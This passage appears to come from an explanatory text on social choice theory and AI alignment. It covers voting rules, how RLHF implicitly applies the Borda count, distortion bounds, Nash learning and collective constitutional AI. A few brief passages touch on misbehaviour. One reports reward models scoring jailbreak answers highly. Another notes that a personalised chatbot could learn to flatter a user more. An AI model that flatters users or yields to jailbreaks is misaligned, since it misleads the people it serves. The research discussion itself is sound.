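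Restricting the kind of preferences people can have is more useful. Suppose Ana wants the thermostat at 18 degrees, Ben at 20 and Chloe at 23. An AI that used the average would set it to about 20.3, and Chloe could get exactly 23 by asking for 31. With the median, it would choose 20 however high a temperature Chloe requested. She could change the result only by asking for less than 20, which would make the room colder. The median is strategyproof here because anyone who wants a different temperature can only move the result further from it by misreporting their preference.

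Designers can also settle for a rule under which people gain little by lying. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe how researchers train such rules to keep "regret" low, meaning the most that anyone could gain by misreporting. They warn that computers estimate regret by searching for the best lie, and can fail to find it. Regret also doesn't measure how much the lie harms other people. Under the sum, Chloe can gain only 1 point by lying, but Ana loses 6 points as a result.

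### Treating a model as a package of impacts

The household AI chooses among three evenings. A chatbot or an allocation system answers a huge number of questions, and its designers choose among settings of a model with billions of parameters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to apply voting theory to such systems.

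They assume that a fixed list of features describes every option, and that each person gives each feature a weight. A person's utility for an option is the sum of its features, each multiplied by that person's weight for it. Suppose an AI decides which of two charities gets a food donation. Charity A's clients are 2 points needier than charity B's, but A is 1 mile further away. Someone who gives 5 to each point of need and −2 to each mile prefers A by 2 × 5 − 1 × 2 = 8.

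Wojtowicz and colleagues compare what an AI delivers with what a coin toss would deliver. If the AI picks charity A 80 percent of the time, its probability of picking A is 0.3 higher than a coin's. It therefore delivers 0.3 × 2 = 0.6 extra points of need and 0.3 extra miles. Averaged over all the questions the AI will face, these amounts make up its impact, a list with one number for each feature. The same person's welfare is 0.6 × 5 − 0.3 × 2 = 2.4. Everyone's welfare depends only on the impact, so designers can decide what they want without considering the parameters.

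The set of possible impacts is convex, so any mixture of two possible impacts is also possible. Each person's welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers in the impact, and so is total welfare. Finding the best impact is therefore a linear optimisation problem, which computers solve well. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that each impact inside the set corresponds to essentially one setting of the model, so designers can choose an impact and work back to the model that produces it. A model can approach the impacts on the edge of the set but never reach them exactly.

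### Voting on each question, or drawing a name

One way to choose an impact is to vote on each question separately. For each question, the AI records only which of the two options each person prefers, then combines these votes by any rule under which an extra vote never hurts an option. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is strategyproof. Exaggerating a preference has no effect because the AI ignores its strength. A person's vote on one question affects only that question, where an honest vote can only help them. Because a person's welfare adds up across questions, voting honestly on each one also gives them the highest total they can get.

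Another rule is random dictatorship. The AI draws one person's name, using probabilities the designers fixed in advance, and does what that person would do. Ana has no reason to misreport her preferences, because her report only matters if her name is drawn, and then she wants the AI to know what she really prefers. Drawing a new name for each question gives everyone the same expected welfare as drawing one name for all of them. Designers can also replace the lottery with a single model whose ordinary randomness has the same average effect, or comes as close to it as they like.

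The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem doesn't rule these methods out, because the assumption about features restricts what people can prefer and the AI may use chance. But both methods ignore how much people care. Suppose the housemates vote on three changes to the house rules. Each change gives two people 1 point and takes 5 from the third, and a different person loses each time. All three changes pass by two votes to one, and each person ends up with 1 + 1 − 5 = −3. Stanford's chapter notes that voting on separate issues generally fails to be efficient in this way. Separate votes also require that people's views on one issue don't depend on the others, but Ana might welcome guests only if the music is off.

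In the household, random dictatorship with equal chances picks the quiet evening one time in three and the party two times in three. The expected total is (14 + 10 + 10)/3, about 11.3, compared with 14 for the quiet evening. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that random dictatorship can deliver almost none of the possible welfare when one person or a small group cares intensely about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite.

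### Setting a floor under each person's welfare

Designers who want a high total without letting anyone fall too far can require each person's welfare to stay above a floor. Because welfare is a weighted sum of the numbers that describe an impact, each floor is a linear constraint, and the computer looks for the highest total among the impacts that meet every floor. The result is the same as maximising a sum that gives extra weight to the people who would otherwise fall below their floors.

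A floor of 0 ensures that nobody does worse than they would from coin tosses. Designers could also limit each person's loss to 5 percent of the most they could have gained, or set the floor as high as possible for everyone at once, which gives the worst-off-first rule. To protect a group, they replace the individual's weights with the group's average. This protects people less than a floor for each member does, because the group's average can meet the floor even when one member is badly harmed.

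In the household, a floor of 3 would rule out the party and poker, since the party leaves Ana with 1 and poker leaves Ben with 2. Chloe then couldn't get the party by exaggerating her score for it. But if she claimed that the quiet evening was worth 0 to her, no evening would meet the floor, and the AI would have to lower the floor. Floors work best when the AI can check claims of harm, for example by looking at Ana's exam timetable.

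### Kidneys, food, chatbots and trolleys

Wojtowicz and colleagues tested these rules on four existing sets of human choices. In one, people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney. In another, 19 people involved in a food charity chose which organisation should get a donation. The third contained 2,387 people's preferences between chatbot answers, and the fourth came from Moral Machine, an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.

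The table shows how much of the best possible total a random dictatorship lost when each person had an equal chance of being picked. It also gives the average majority margin, which is the share of people on the larger side of a question minus the share on the smaller side.

| Decisions | Welfare lost | Average majority margin |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 66 points |
| Chatbot answers | 26.0% | 60 points |
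| Food distribution | 31.0% | 52 points |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 41 points |

The loss was smaller where people agreed more. Four datasets are too few to establish a pattern, but Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the distance of people's preferences from the average limits the loss. None of the four came near the worst case. Even so, between a sixth and two-fifths of the benefit is a lot to give up for honesty, and doing so is worthwhile only where people are likely to lie.

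On chatbot answers, some people did worse than they would have with coin tosses, both when the AI maximised total welfare and under random dictatorship. A floor on each person's welfare prevented this but lowered average welfare, and higher floors lowered it more. Most of the loss came from protecting a few people whose preferences conflicted with nearly everyone else's.

The evidence supported the assumption about features fairly well. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested a more flexible formula, in which an extra year on the waiting list might matter less to someone the longer a patient had already waited. The flexible formula was clearly better at predicting choices only for kidneys, where it raised accuracy from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. Even there, using the simpler formula reduced welfare by only about 1 percent. On Moral Machine, though, the simple formula predicted people's choices correctly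 only 60 percent of the time, so the welfare figures for Moral Machine are based on very rough estimates of what people wanted.

The percentages measure how well an outcome satisfies the views of the people who chose between kidney patients. Those people were saying what strangers should get, which Dworkin calls an external preference. The 15.7 percent loss therefore means that their views were less well satisfied, not that patients were less healthy. The totals also assume that different people's weights are comparable in size. The study estimated those weights from each person's choices, using a formula in which someone who chooses more consistently appears to care more, so a decisive person may count for more than a hesitant one who has just as much at stake.

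### Matching the rule to the decision

Adding up scores makes most sense when the AI has good evidence of how much is at stake for people and doesn't have to rely on what they say. It also suits long series of small decisions, because someone who loses one will probably win another. It is a bad rule for a single decision that could ruin somebody, unless designers combine it with a floor on how badly anyone can fare.

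Putting the worst-off first is easier to defend when the lowest score means something like going without medicine. If it only means a slightly dull evening, the rule can require everyone else to give up a lot for a tiny improvement. Multiplying the scores is a compromise between this rule and adding them, and it works well in bargaining when everyone knows what will happen if the talks fail. Flatmates dividing the bedrooms in a new house might use it, with each person's current room as the fallback.

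Pairwise majority is a good choice when the stakes are similar for everyone, or when people don't trust the AI to judge whose stakes are higher. It is easy to check, and it is hard to manipulate by lying when there are only two options or when the options can be ordered along a line, like temperatures. The Borda count works better for long lists of options, and *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) notes that the usual form of RLHF produces the same ranking. But the Borda count needs voters who have little reason to lie about their preferences, and someone other than the voters should draw up the list.

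Random dictatorship suits repeated, minor choices, such as whose music plays in the kitchen, when people would otherwise exaggerate their preferences. Few people would accept it for decisions about surgery, or about music the night before an exam.

The AI can see Ana's exam in the calendar, so for this evening it has a good reason to use a rule that accounts for the strength of her preference. Chloe could reply that in a shared house two votes should beat one. But voting would give Chloe her party and adding up the scores would give Ana her quiet evening, so neither is a neutral judge of which rule to use.

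## What training on human feedback already does

Companies that train chatbots on human feedback also have to combine the preferences of people who disagree. The formula that turns raters' comparisons into scores already contains a rule for doing this, so nobody has to choose one. An and Du observe that the rule is often the Borda count, even when designers mean to take no position on how to combine preferences.

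### The Bradley–Terry model

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the formula in 1952. If *r*(*y*) is the score of answer *y*, the Bradley–Terry model says that a rater prefers *y* to another answer *z* with probability

*P*(*y* beats *z*) = 1/(1 + e^−(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*z*)))

Training looks for the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. It does this by minimising a loss, to which each comparison adds

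ln(1 + e^−(*r*(winner) − *r*(loser)))

A comparison adds 0.31 to the loss if the winning answer scores one point more than the losing answer, 0.69 if their scores are equal, and 1.31 if the winning answer scores one point less. Training reduces the loss, so it raises the scores of answers that win and lowers the scores of those that lose.

The model gives each answer one score, regardless of who is judging it. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that this treats raters as interchangeable. If two raters disagree, the model treats their difference as random error in measuring the same quality. That is reasonable when raters check arithmetic, but not when Ana wants a quiet evening and Chloe wants a party.

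### Why the scores follow the Borda count

Suppose developers have unlimited comparisons, draw both answers in each pair at random from the same pool, and let every answer have any score. The learned scores then rank the answers by how often each one beats a random answer from the pool, which is the Borda ranking. The proof that Halpern and colleagues give is short:

1. At the lowest possible loss, a tiny change in one answer's score makes no difference to the loss. Calculus shows that this happens only when the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over all opponents, equals its actual average win rate.
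2. The predicted average depends on the answer's own score and on the pool of opponents. The pool is the same for every answer, so a higher score always means a higher predicted average.
3. The predicted and actual averages are equal, so the answer with the higher score also has the higher actual average.

In the household example, suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe compare the three evenings many times. They always choose the one with the higher corrected score, and Chloe tosses a coin between poker and the quiet evening. The best-fitting scores are then about 1.22 for the party, 0.98 for the quiet evening and 0 for poker.

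| Comparison | Actual share of choices | Share the model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Party over quiet evening | 67% | 56% |
| Party over poker | 67% | 77% |
| Quiet evening over poker | 83% | 73% |

The model gets every pair wrong, but its averages are right. It predicts that the party wins 67 percent of its comparisons and the quiet evening wins 58 percent, which matches the actual results. An AI trained on these scores would choose the party, as the Borda count did.

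The result also covers direct preference optimisation (DPO), a popular method that trains the chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model. But the conditions often don't hold in practice. Stanford's textbook chapter notes that developers may show raters long or controversial answers more often than others, and that different groups of raters may judge different pairs. Either can change which answer ranks highest.

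Many developers also change the rule unintentionally when they try to clean up noisy data by collecting several labels for each pair and training only on the majority's choice. Halpern and colleagues explain that this produces the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many others they beat in a majority vote. Suppose 60 raters rank three answers A, B, C and 40 rank them B, C, A. A wins 60 percent of the time against each of the others. B wins 40 percent of the time against A but always beats C, so its average is 70 percent and it comes first under the Borda count. If developers take majority votes first, A comes first because it beats both of the others.

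### When a minority cares more

Now suppose there are only two answers, A and B. Sixty users each gain 1 point from A and nothing from B, while the other 40 each gain 5 points from B and nothing from A. If everyone chooses the answer they like more, A wins by 60 to 40 and gets a score about 0.41 higher. But giving everyone A produces a total gain of 60 points, while giving everyone B produces 200.

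Further training can turn this small difference in scores into a large difference in behaviour. In the idealised form of RLHF, training multiplies the starting model's probability of giving each answer by e^(*k* × score), then rescales the results to add up to 1. *k* sets how strongly training favours high scores. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the trained model gives A 60 percent of the time when *k* is 1, 88 percent when it is 5 and 98 percent when it is 10.

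More data would not help. If the 60 users gained 5 points from A and the 40 gained only 1 from B, they would make the same choices, but A would now be better by 300 points to 40. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves more generally that, even with unlimited comparisons, no fixed method of learning scores from them can always rank answers by their average utility.

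They call the missing information hidden context, meaning anything that affects a rater's choice but is not in the reward model's input. In their example, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US scheme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but some students never find out how they could afford college.

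Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that the Borda count replaces each person's utility for an answer with that answer's percentile among all the answers, and then averages the percentiles. If two students each have a first choice, the two choices count equally, even if one would change a student's life and the other is only marginally more convenient. This isn't always bad. They note that a system that catered to whoever had the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. The learned ranking also matches the ranking by average utility when the hidden differences affect every answer in the same random way, as they might if raters mostly agreed but sometimes made mistakes.

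Hidden context can also come from the instructions raters receive. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on a public dataset from Anthropic, in which some raters had chosen the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful answer higher in 52 percent of cases, compared with 4 percent for the model trained on the harmlessness labels and 25 percent for the model trained on both.

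Their remedy is to have the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer instead of one. A wide range suggests that raters were judging by different standards. When the researchers ranked answers by the low end of this range, the better of their two versions ranked the harmful answer higher in 13 percent of cases. It was slightly worse than the ordinary model at identifying helpful answers (66 percent against 68). These are tests of reward models, so they don't show how a chatbot trained with one would behave. Ranking by the low end also suits harmful requests better than it suits questions about the Pell Grant, because it would penalise any answer that one group loves and another dislikes.

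### Near-duplicate answers

The example with answers A, B and C shows a different problem if C is a copy of B with a spelling mistake. Everyone prefers B to its misspelt copy, which raises B's average from 40 percent to 70 and puts it ahead of A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B. B does have the larger total gain here, but the average favours it only by luck, since a misspelt copy of A would have increased A's lead instead.

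Chatbots produce many versions of the same answer with small differences in wording, so a reward model's training data is full of such copies. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, note that developers can merge exact duplicates before training, but not answers that differ by a synonym or a point of grammar. They propose giving less weight to answers that closely resemble many others. Adding another copy then makes little difference, because the copies share their weight. Developers still have to choose a measure of similarity that doesn't treat two medical answers as copies when they differ only in the word "not".

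### When everyone agrees and the model does not

If every rater prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher score. The Borda count guarantees this, but only if each answer's score can be set independently of the others. A reward model has to score answers that no rater has seen, so it calculates scores from features that many answers share. Ge, Halpern and colleagues proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) that the guarantee can then fail.

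In a simple case, a reward model scores answers by giving fixed weights to two features, detail and warmth. Answer A has 2 points of detail and 1 of warmth, B has 1 of each, and C has none of either. Sixty percent of raters like detail and warmth equally, so they rank the answers A, B, C. The other 40 percent care only about having less detail, so they rank them C, B, A. The two rankings are opposite, and the best fit puts B's score halfway between the other two. Going from B to A adds a point of detail, while going from C to B adds a point of detail and a point of warmth. Since both steps must raise the score equally, the model gives warmth no weight.

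Suppose an answer D is slightly less detailed than C but warmer by a slightly larger amount. Both groups prefer D to C, but the model gives D the lower score because it has less detail. Including D in the training data does not fix this if the data also contains copies of A and B. D is so similar to C that the comparison between them hardly affects the fit, so the raters' disagreements over the other answers determine the weights.

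A more flexible reward model may not solve the problem. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Alexandros Hollender and Sonja Kraiczy prove that failures remain possible with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some small neural networks. They also find that choosing comparisons that cover all directions of difference evenly can restore the guarantee for models with fixed weights. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) changes the training method instead and reports fewer such failures on synthetic and real preference data.

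These proofs show that failures can happen, but they don't show that failures are common in the large networks companies use. Thousands of raters will also rarely be unanimous, so the result matters more when developers combine a short list of principles. In that case, an answer that is both less helpful and more toxic than another could still get the higher score.

### How much welfare a method can lose

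In the example of the 60 and 40 users, we assumed that people always choose the answer they like more. If they choose with Bradley–Terry noise instead, the 60 pick A only 73 percent of the time, because they gain 1 point from it, while the 40 pick B more than 99 percent of the time. B then wins by 56 to 44. Noise helps here because people with more at stake choose more consistently. But if everyone's gains were four times as large, even the 60 would almost always pick the answer they like more, and A would win again by 59 to 41.

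*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) works out how much average utility a method can lose in general. The paper puts every user's utilities between 0 and 1 and uses a number β for how reliably people choose the answer they like more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users may get only half the average utility they could have had.

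They prove that if each user makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

If people choose their least favourite answer over their favourite 1 percent of the time, β is about 4.6 and the limit is about 2.34. A population much like the one in their proof shows why. About 19 percent of users give one special answer a utility of 1 and every other answer 0, while the remaining 81 percent give the special answer 0 and every other answer 0.1. The minority nearly always chooses the special answer, and the majority chooses against it only 61 percent of the time, so it wins about half its comparisons, as every other answer does. The comparison data therefore can't distinguish the special answer from the others, even though its average utility is 0.19 and each of the others averages about 0.08.

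The table gives the worst-case distortion when β is 4.6 and data is unlimited. The last column applies when developers limit how far training can move the model from its starting point, as they usually do.

| Method | No limit on change | Limit on change |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per user | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| Nash learning | 2.34 | 2.34 |
| RLHF | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | Can grow exponentially with β |

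RLHF does so badly in the last column because of cases like this one. Raters mostly see pairs that include a popular answer C, which the starting model almost never gives. Most users love C, like A a little and get nothing from B, while a tiny minority loves B. When raters compare A with C, nearly everyone picks C. When they compare B with C, the minority picks B, which is enough to give B a slightly higher score than A. The limit stops the model from learning to give C, so it must choose between A and B, and it picks B, which almost nobody likes.

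This case depends on raters seeing very different answers from those the model usually gives. Gölz and colleagues leave open how badly RLHF can do when raters see the model's usual answers. The exponential bound is therefore a reason to collect comparisons from the model's own answers, not an estimate of the damage in current chatbots. If developers pair related answers for comparison, RLHF's distortion can be unlimited.

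### How Nash learning works

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of the same name that trains a model to predict which of two answers people would prefer, instead of giving each answer a score. The prediction serves as the payoff in a game where two chatbots each give an answer and the one whose answer people prefer wins. Training looks for a chatbot that no other chatbot would beat more than half the time.

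*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) explains that scores cannot represent a cycle, which is one reason to drop them. The household came close to a majority cycle, in which each evening loses to another by two votes to one. In such a cycle, Nash learning picks each evening a third of the time, and no other plan beats that mixture on average. If one option beats all the others, Nash learning always picks it.

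The welfare guarantee follows from the same property. The trained chatbot wins at least half the time against every rival that stays within the limit on change, including the one with the highest average utility for users. If that rival were vastly better, users would choose its answers more often than the chatbot's. So the rival can be better only by an amount small enough to be obscured by the noise in people's choices.

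To find such a chatbot, Munos and colleagues repeatedly train the current model against a blend of itself and the starting model. They prove that this converges when the chatbot has a separate adjustable probability for every answer. Language models have too many possible answers for that, and *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (2026) notes that drawing answers exactly from the blend is difficult. Developers therefore need approximations.

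The misspelt copy doesn't change the result under Nash learning, because A still beats both versions of B by 60 to 40, but Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can affect the method in other cases. Nash learning does nothing for the 40 users when people choose without noise. A wins the vote, so everyone gets A and the total gain is 60, as under RLHF with a large *k*. In the household, it picks the party. It is the best method in the worst case that Gölz and colleagues consider, but it counts votes rather than gains.

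### Repairs for users who disagree

Researchers have proposed several ways to serve users who want different things. The table applies them to the 60 users who gain 1 point from A and the 40 who gain 5 from B.

| Method | What users get | Total gain | What developers must know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash learning | A for everyone | 60 | Which answer won each comparison |
| Worst-group training | A five times in six, otherwise B | 83 | Each rater's group, and gains on a common scale |
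| A mixture of models | A 60 percent of the time, otherwise B | 116 | Which answer won each comparison |
| Maximising the total | B for everyone | 200 | Gains on a common scale |
| A model for each group or person | Each user's favourite | 260 | Each rater's group or identity, and each later user's |

Worst-group training fits a reward model to each group of raters, then trains the chatbot to maximise the lowest group's expected reward. Gölz and colleagues mention one version, MaxMin-RLHF, by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues. In the example, it gives B only one time in six, because the 40 users gain so much from B that this is enough to make the two groups' expected rewards equal. The group with more at stake therefore gets its favourite less often. Because everyone within each group agrees, comparisons alone would not show that one group gains 5 and the other 1. Worst-group training protects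 minorities from being ignored, but it needs a common scale for the groups' gains, which comparisons don't provide.

Developers can also train several models and draw one at random for each request. Halpern and three colleagues have a method that looks for a small set of reward models that together reproduce how people split on each pair, without first sorting raters into groups. Minority views then still appear in the chatbot's answers, but a student who needs to hear about the Pell Grant would hear about it only some of the time.

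She would do better if the chatbot knew something about her. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to give different groups different answers. Each rater makes one comparison, and the developers record which groups the rater belongs to. The groups can overlap, so a user might be both a parent and over 60. The method keeps a recommended mix of answers for each group, gives each user a blend of their groups' mixes, and updates those mixes after each comparison. With enough data, every group gets at least the guarantee that ordinary Nash learning gives the whole population. If a group's members share a favourite answer, the method does nearly as well for them as the best single policy for that group.

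Brodkey and colleagues tested this on ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people, which they turned into simulated comparisons. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, compared with 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning. Serving the coffees at random gave 1.12, so ordinary Nash learning, which learns one policy for everyone, was worse for the worst-served group than random choice. In a second test, a Claude model rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" while playing people of different ages and backgrounds, and the corresponding figures were 1.07 and 1.36. The results are encouraging, but the researchers picked the coffee groups partly by judgement after looking at some of the data, and they did not train a language model in either test. Reaching the same accuracy for a group that makes up 1 percent of users also takes about ten times as many comparisons overall as for one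 that makes up 10 percent.

Group labels help only if they predict what people want. Personalisation instead estimates a reward function for each user. Halpern and colleagues explain that nobody makes enough comparisons to train a whole model, so these methods assume that everyone's tastes are mixtures of a few common patterns and use a handful of choices to find each user's mixture. This requires several comparisons from the same person. Personalisation may narrow what people read and confirm what they already believe, and a chatbot that learns that a user enjoys flattery could flatter that user more.

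Another approach is to collect more informative labels. With one comparison per rater, developers cannot distinguish a population that is indifferent between two answers from one in which half strongly prefer one answer and half strongly prefer the other. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per rater are enough to distinguish them, under certain assumptions about how preferences depend on an answer's features. The time a rater takes to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel. Developers could also ask for scores, and Siththaranjan and colleagues show that fitting a model to honest scores recovers average utility. But raters who know how the company will use their scores may exaggerate them.

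Personalisation achieves the highest total in the table because one user's answer leaves the others no worse off. But Ana, Ben and Chloe can't each have their own evening in the same house. Many disputes about chatbots raise the same problem, because they are about what the chatbot should tell other people, such as whether it should explain how to make a bomb.

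## Agreeing on rules instead of adding up preferences

People who disagree about much of what a chatbot should say might still agree that it shouldn't explain how to make a bomb. Some philosophers and AI researchers think designers should look for agreements like this instead of trying to satisfy as many preferences as possible. In their view, even an AI that corrected, filtered and combined preferences perfectly would have the wrong goal.

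### Principles that people with different morals can accept

The philosopher Iason Gabriel made an early case for this in 2020. He considered several things an AI might follow and found a problem with each. People can deliberately instruct an AI to do harm. Their preferences can be compulsive like Ben's or malicious like Chloe's, even when they know all the facts. Even a person's real interests are not a safe guide, since stealing might be in someone's interest even if they have no right to do it.

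Gabriel concluded that an AI should follow moral principles, which can determine when it should defer to instructions or preferences and when it should not. The difficulty is choosing them. Suppose some programmers were sure they had found the true moral theory. Gabriel, following Rawls, thinks reasonable people would still disagree with them, whatever evidence and arguments they offered. If the programmers built their theory into a powerful AI, they would impose it on everyone else. He therefore looks for a fair way to choose principles that people can each accept for their own reasons.

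One option is to start from what people already agree on. A Catholic and an atheist may both oppose torture without agreeing on why. Gabriel suggests starting with human rights. He thinks rights against violence have wide support but give an AI little guidance when violence isn't at stake, while rights to health care or education would guide it more but have less support. A second option is to use the principles people would choose behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, where they don't know their own place in society. Gabriel expects them to choose safety, some human control, and perhaps a requirement that AI benefit the worst-off. A third option is to let people discuss principles and vote on them.

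People can agree on a principle but mean different things by it. Gabriel cites a review of 84 ethical guidelines for AI, which found that the guidelines were converging on five principles, including transparency and fairness, but differed in how they interpreted them. Two people who both want a bank's AI to be fair may disagree about whether it should apply one lending rule to everyone or approve the same share of applicants from each group.

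### Preferences as evidence of something else

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) share Gabriel's doubts about preferences but find it unclear how to put a general instruction to act morally into practice. They propose a narrower alternative.

They begin by claiming that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, which a ranking leaves out. Ana gives the quiet evening 7 because she has an exam. If the university postpones the exam, an AI needs to know her reason, not just the numbers, to tell that her scores have probably changed.

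Some options may also not be comparable on a single scale. Suppose Ana can't decide between a law degree and a music degree. If she gave them equal utility, a $500 grant for studying law would make her prefer law, but she may be just as undecided with the grant. No utilities fit this pattern, because music would have to equal law both with and without the grant, and law with the grant has to score higher. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think an assistant should then help her understand the choice without pretending to know which degree is better.

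Preferences also change, and as with Bob and his conspiracy theories, an AI can't tell from the preferences alone whether to serve the earlier or the later ones.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that RLHF already aims at something other than preferences. When a company asks raters which of two answers is less harmful, the raters judge the answers against a standard rather than report what they want for themselves. The reward model then learns an approximation of that standard. On this view, preferences are evidence of what people care about, and designers are wrong to treat them as the goal.

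Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that an AI should meet the standards that suit its role. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road. A good general assistant should admit what it does not know about a person, respect her values as well as her latest request, let those values develop without manipulating them, and take account of other people. They want everyone with a stake in a system to negotiate its standards, so different systems could have different ones.

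Their example is a chatbot that can write copyrighted stories. Most users say they would enjoy this, so adding up their answers favours allowing it, but the writers who hold the copyrights might deserve a veto. Even if the survey included the writers, as it should, the small pleasures of enough users could still outweigh the writers' losses. A veto would prevent this, as would guaranteeing each writer a minimum level of welfare.

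Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add two practical objections to an AI that maximises the preferences of all humanity. The calculation would be impossibly large, and companies and governments have no incentive to build an AI that weighs everyone else's interests equally with their own. These are good objections to a single AI that plans for the whole world, but much weaker ones to a household AI that adds up three people's scores.

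### Full-stack alignment

An AI can follow its owner's standards and still serve people badly if the owner has the wrong goals. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how this happens on a social media platform. A user wants meaningful connection with other people. The platform measures this as daily active use, advertisers as views of their adverts, and investors as quarterly revenue. None of these measures distinguishes friendship from a compulsion to scroll. Full-stack alignment means changing AI systems and the institutions around them together, so that both respond to what people value.

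Edelman and colleagues object to preferences because they mix values with everything else that affects a choice. Someone who puts her career before her relationships makes the same choices whether she is ambitious or under pressure from her family. They also object to plain written rules. Suppose a chatbot is told to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. It could give her the answers so that she passes, refuse so that she learns, or explain only the ideas. The word "helpful" does not settle which, and the chatbot may interpret the word differently next time.

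They propose what they call thick models of value, which put some structure on what can count as a value or a norm. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences but not what they can say. For example, a model could count as values only things that people see as part of living well, leaving out mere means such as acquiring wealth. It could count a norm only if a community follows it. It could also require a reason for thinking that a new value improves on an old one, such as that it corrects something the old one overlooked. If a user said she wanted to live healthily, an assistant built this way might find out that she cares about having energy and enjoying exercise, and would not simply try to improve her blood test results.

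The structure could extend to markets. Edelman and colleagues imagine an intermediary that bargains with an AI company on behalf of thousands of users and pays the company according to how much the users' lives improve by their own standards. They admit that such models are still mostly theoretical. The intermediary would need a way to measure how well people's lives are going that the company could not game, and no such measure exists.

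The comparison with grammar also makes the proposal sound more neutral than it is. A person may insist that she wants to be rich for its own sake. If designers leave wealth out of the model because they consider it only a means, they are filtering her preferences. Even if she is mistaken, they owe her a justification, just as they would if they had laundered her preferences.

### Rules also need a method of choice

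Halpern and colleagues reply most directly to the whole approach. They point out that making a list of principles for an AI still requires combining people's preferences about principles, and that somebody must still use discretion when the principles conflict. Arrow's theorem applies to rankings of house rules as much as to rankings of evenings, and majority preferences can form a cycle over either.

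Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that an agreement differs from a sum because each person must have a reason to accept it, and nobody needs to put everyone's gains on one scale. They also expect people to agree on a few norms more easily than on a way of ranking every possible outcome. This seems right for many everyday rules. Ana, Ben and Chloe could agree to have no parties before exams without working out how many points an exam is worth. But when everyone has to agree, anyone who likes things as they are can block a change.

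Negotiation also favours people who have a good alternative to an agreement. Suppose Ana and Chloe are dividing ten evenings between quiet ones, each worth 1 point to Ana, and parties, each worth 1 point to Chloe. If they fail to agree, both get nothing. Nash's product rule gives each of them five evenings, because 5 × 5 is the largest product available. Now suppose Chloe has a friend with a large flat, where she could have four parties without Ana's consent. Her gain from an agreement is only what she gets above 4. If Ana gets *x* evenings, the product is *x*(10 − *x* − 4), which is largest when *x* is 3. Ana now gets three evenings and Chloe gets seven, even though their preferences haven't changed.

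Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognise the problem and suggest that an agreement might count as fair only if the parties started from a fair position, or that designers should have to justify an AI's standards to each person on grounds nobody could reasonably reject. Either condition would help Ana. But people disagree about which starting positions are fair and which objections are reasonable, so somebody must judge that before the negotiation can settle anything. Future people and animals have no bargaining power, so they depend entirely on that judgement.

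Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that if negotiations fail, an AI could follow the norms people would have agreed to. This saves time, but as with trades of rights, an AI that predicts consent instead of asking for it may predict wrongly. They also suggest letting people run separate AI systems where this does little harm to others. They accept that the dangerous disagreements are those in which one person's AI harms others, and hope that people will at least agree on minimal safety standards.

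### A constitution from a thousand Americans

Anthropic developed a training method called constitutional AI, which replaces some human ratings with a written list of principles. A model reads two answers and a principle, such as an instruction to choose the more respectful answer, and picks the one that better fits the principle. These choices help to train the chatbot. In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, let members of the public write the list. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

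The researchers recruited 1,002 US adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region, but screened out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on one another's statements. They could add their own statements after voting on 30. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The researchers then removed duplicates and statements that were nonsensical, hateful or irrelevant, which left 275.

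Polis sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted. For each statement, the researchers multiplied the estimated share of one group that agreed with it by the estimated share of the other. They kept the statements with the highest products until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723. The following invented example shows the effect when the larger group has two-thirds of the participants.

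| Statement | Larger group agrees | Smaller group agrees | All participants agree | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 98% | 70% | 89% | 0.69 | Left out |
| Second | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 | Kept |

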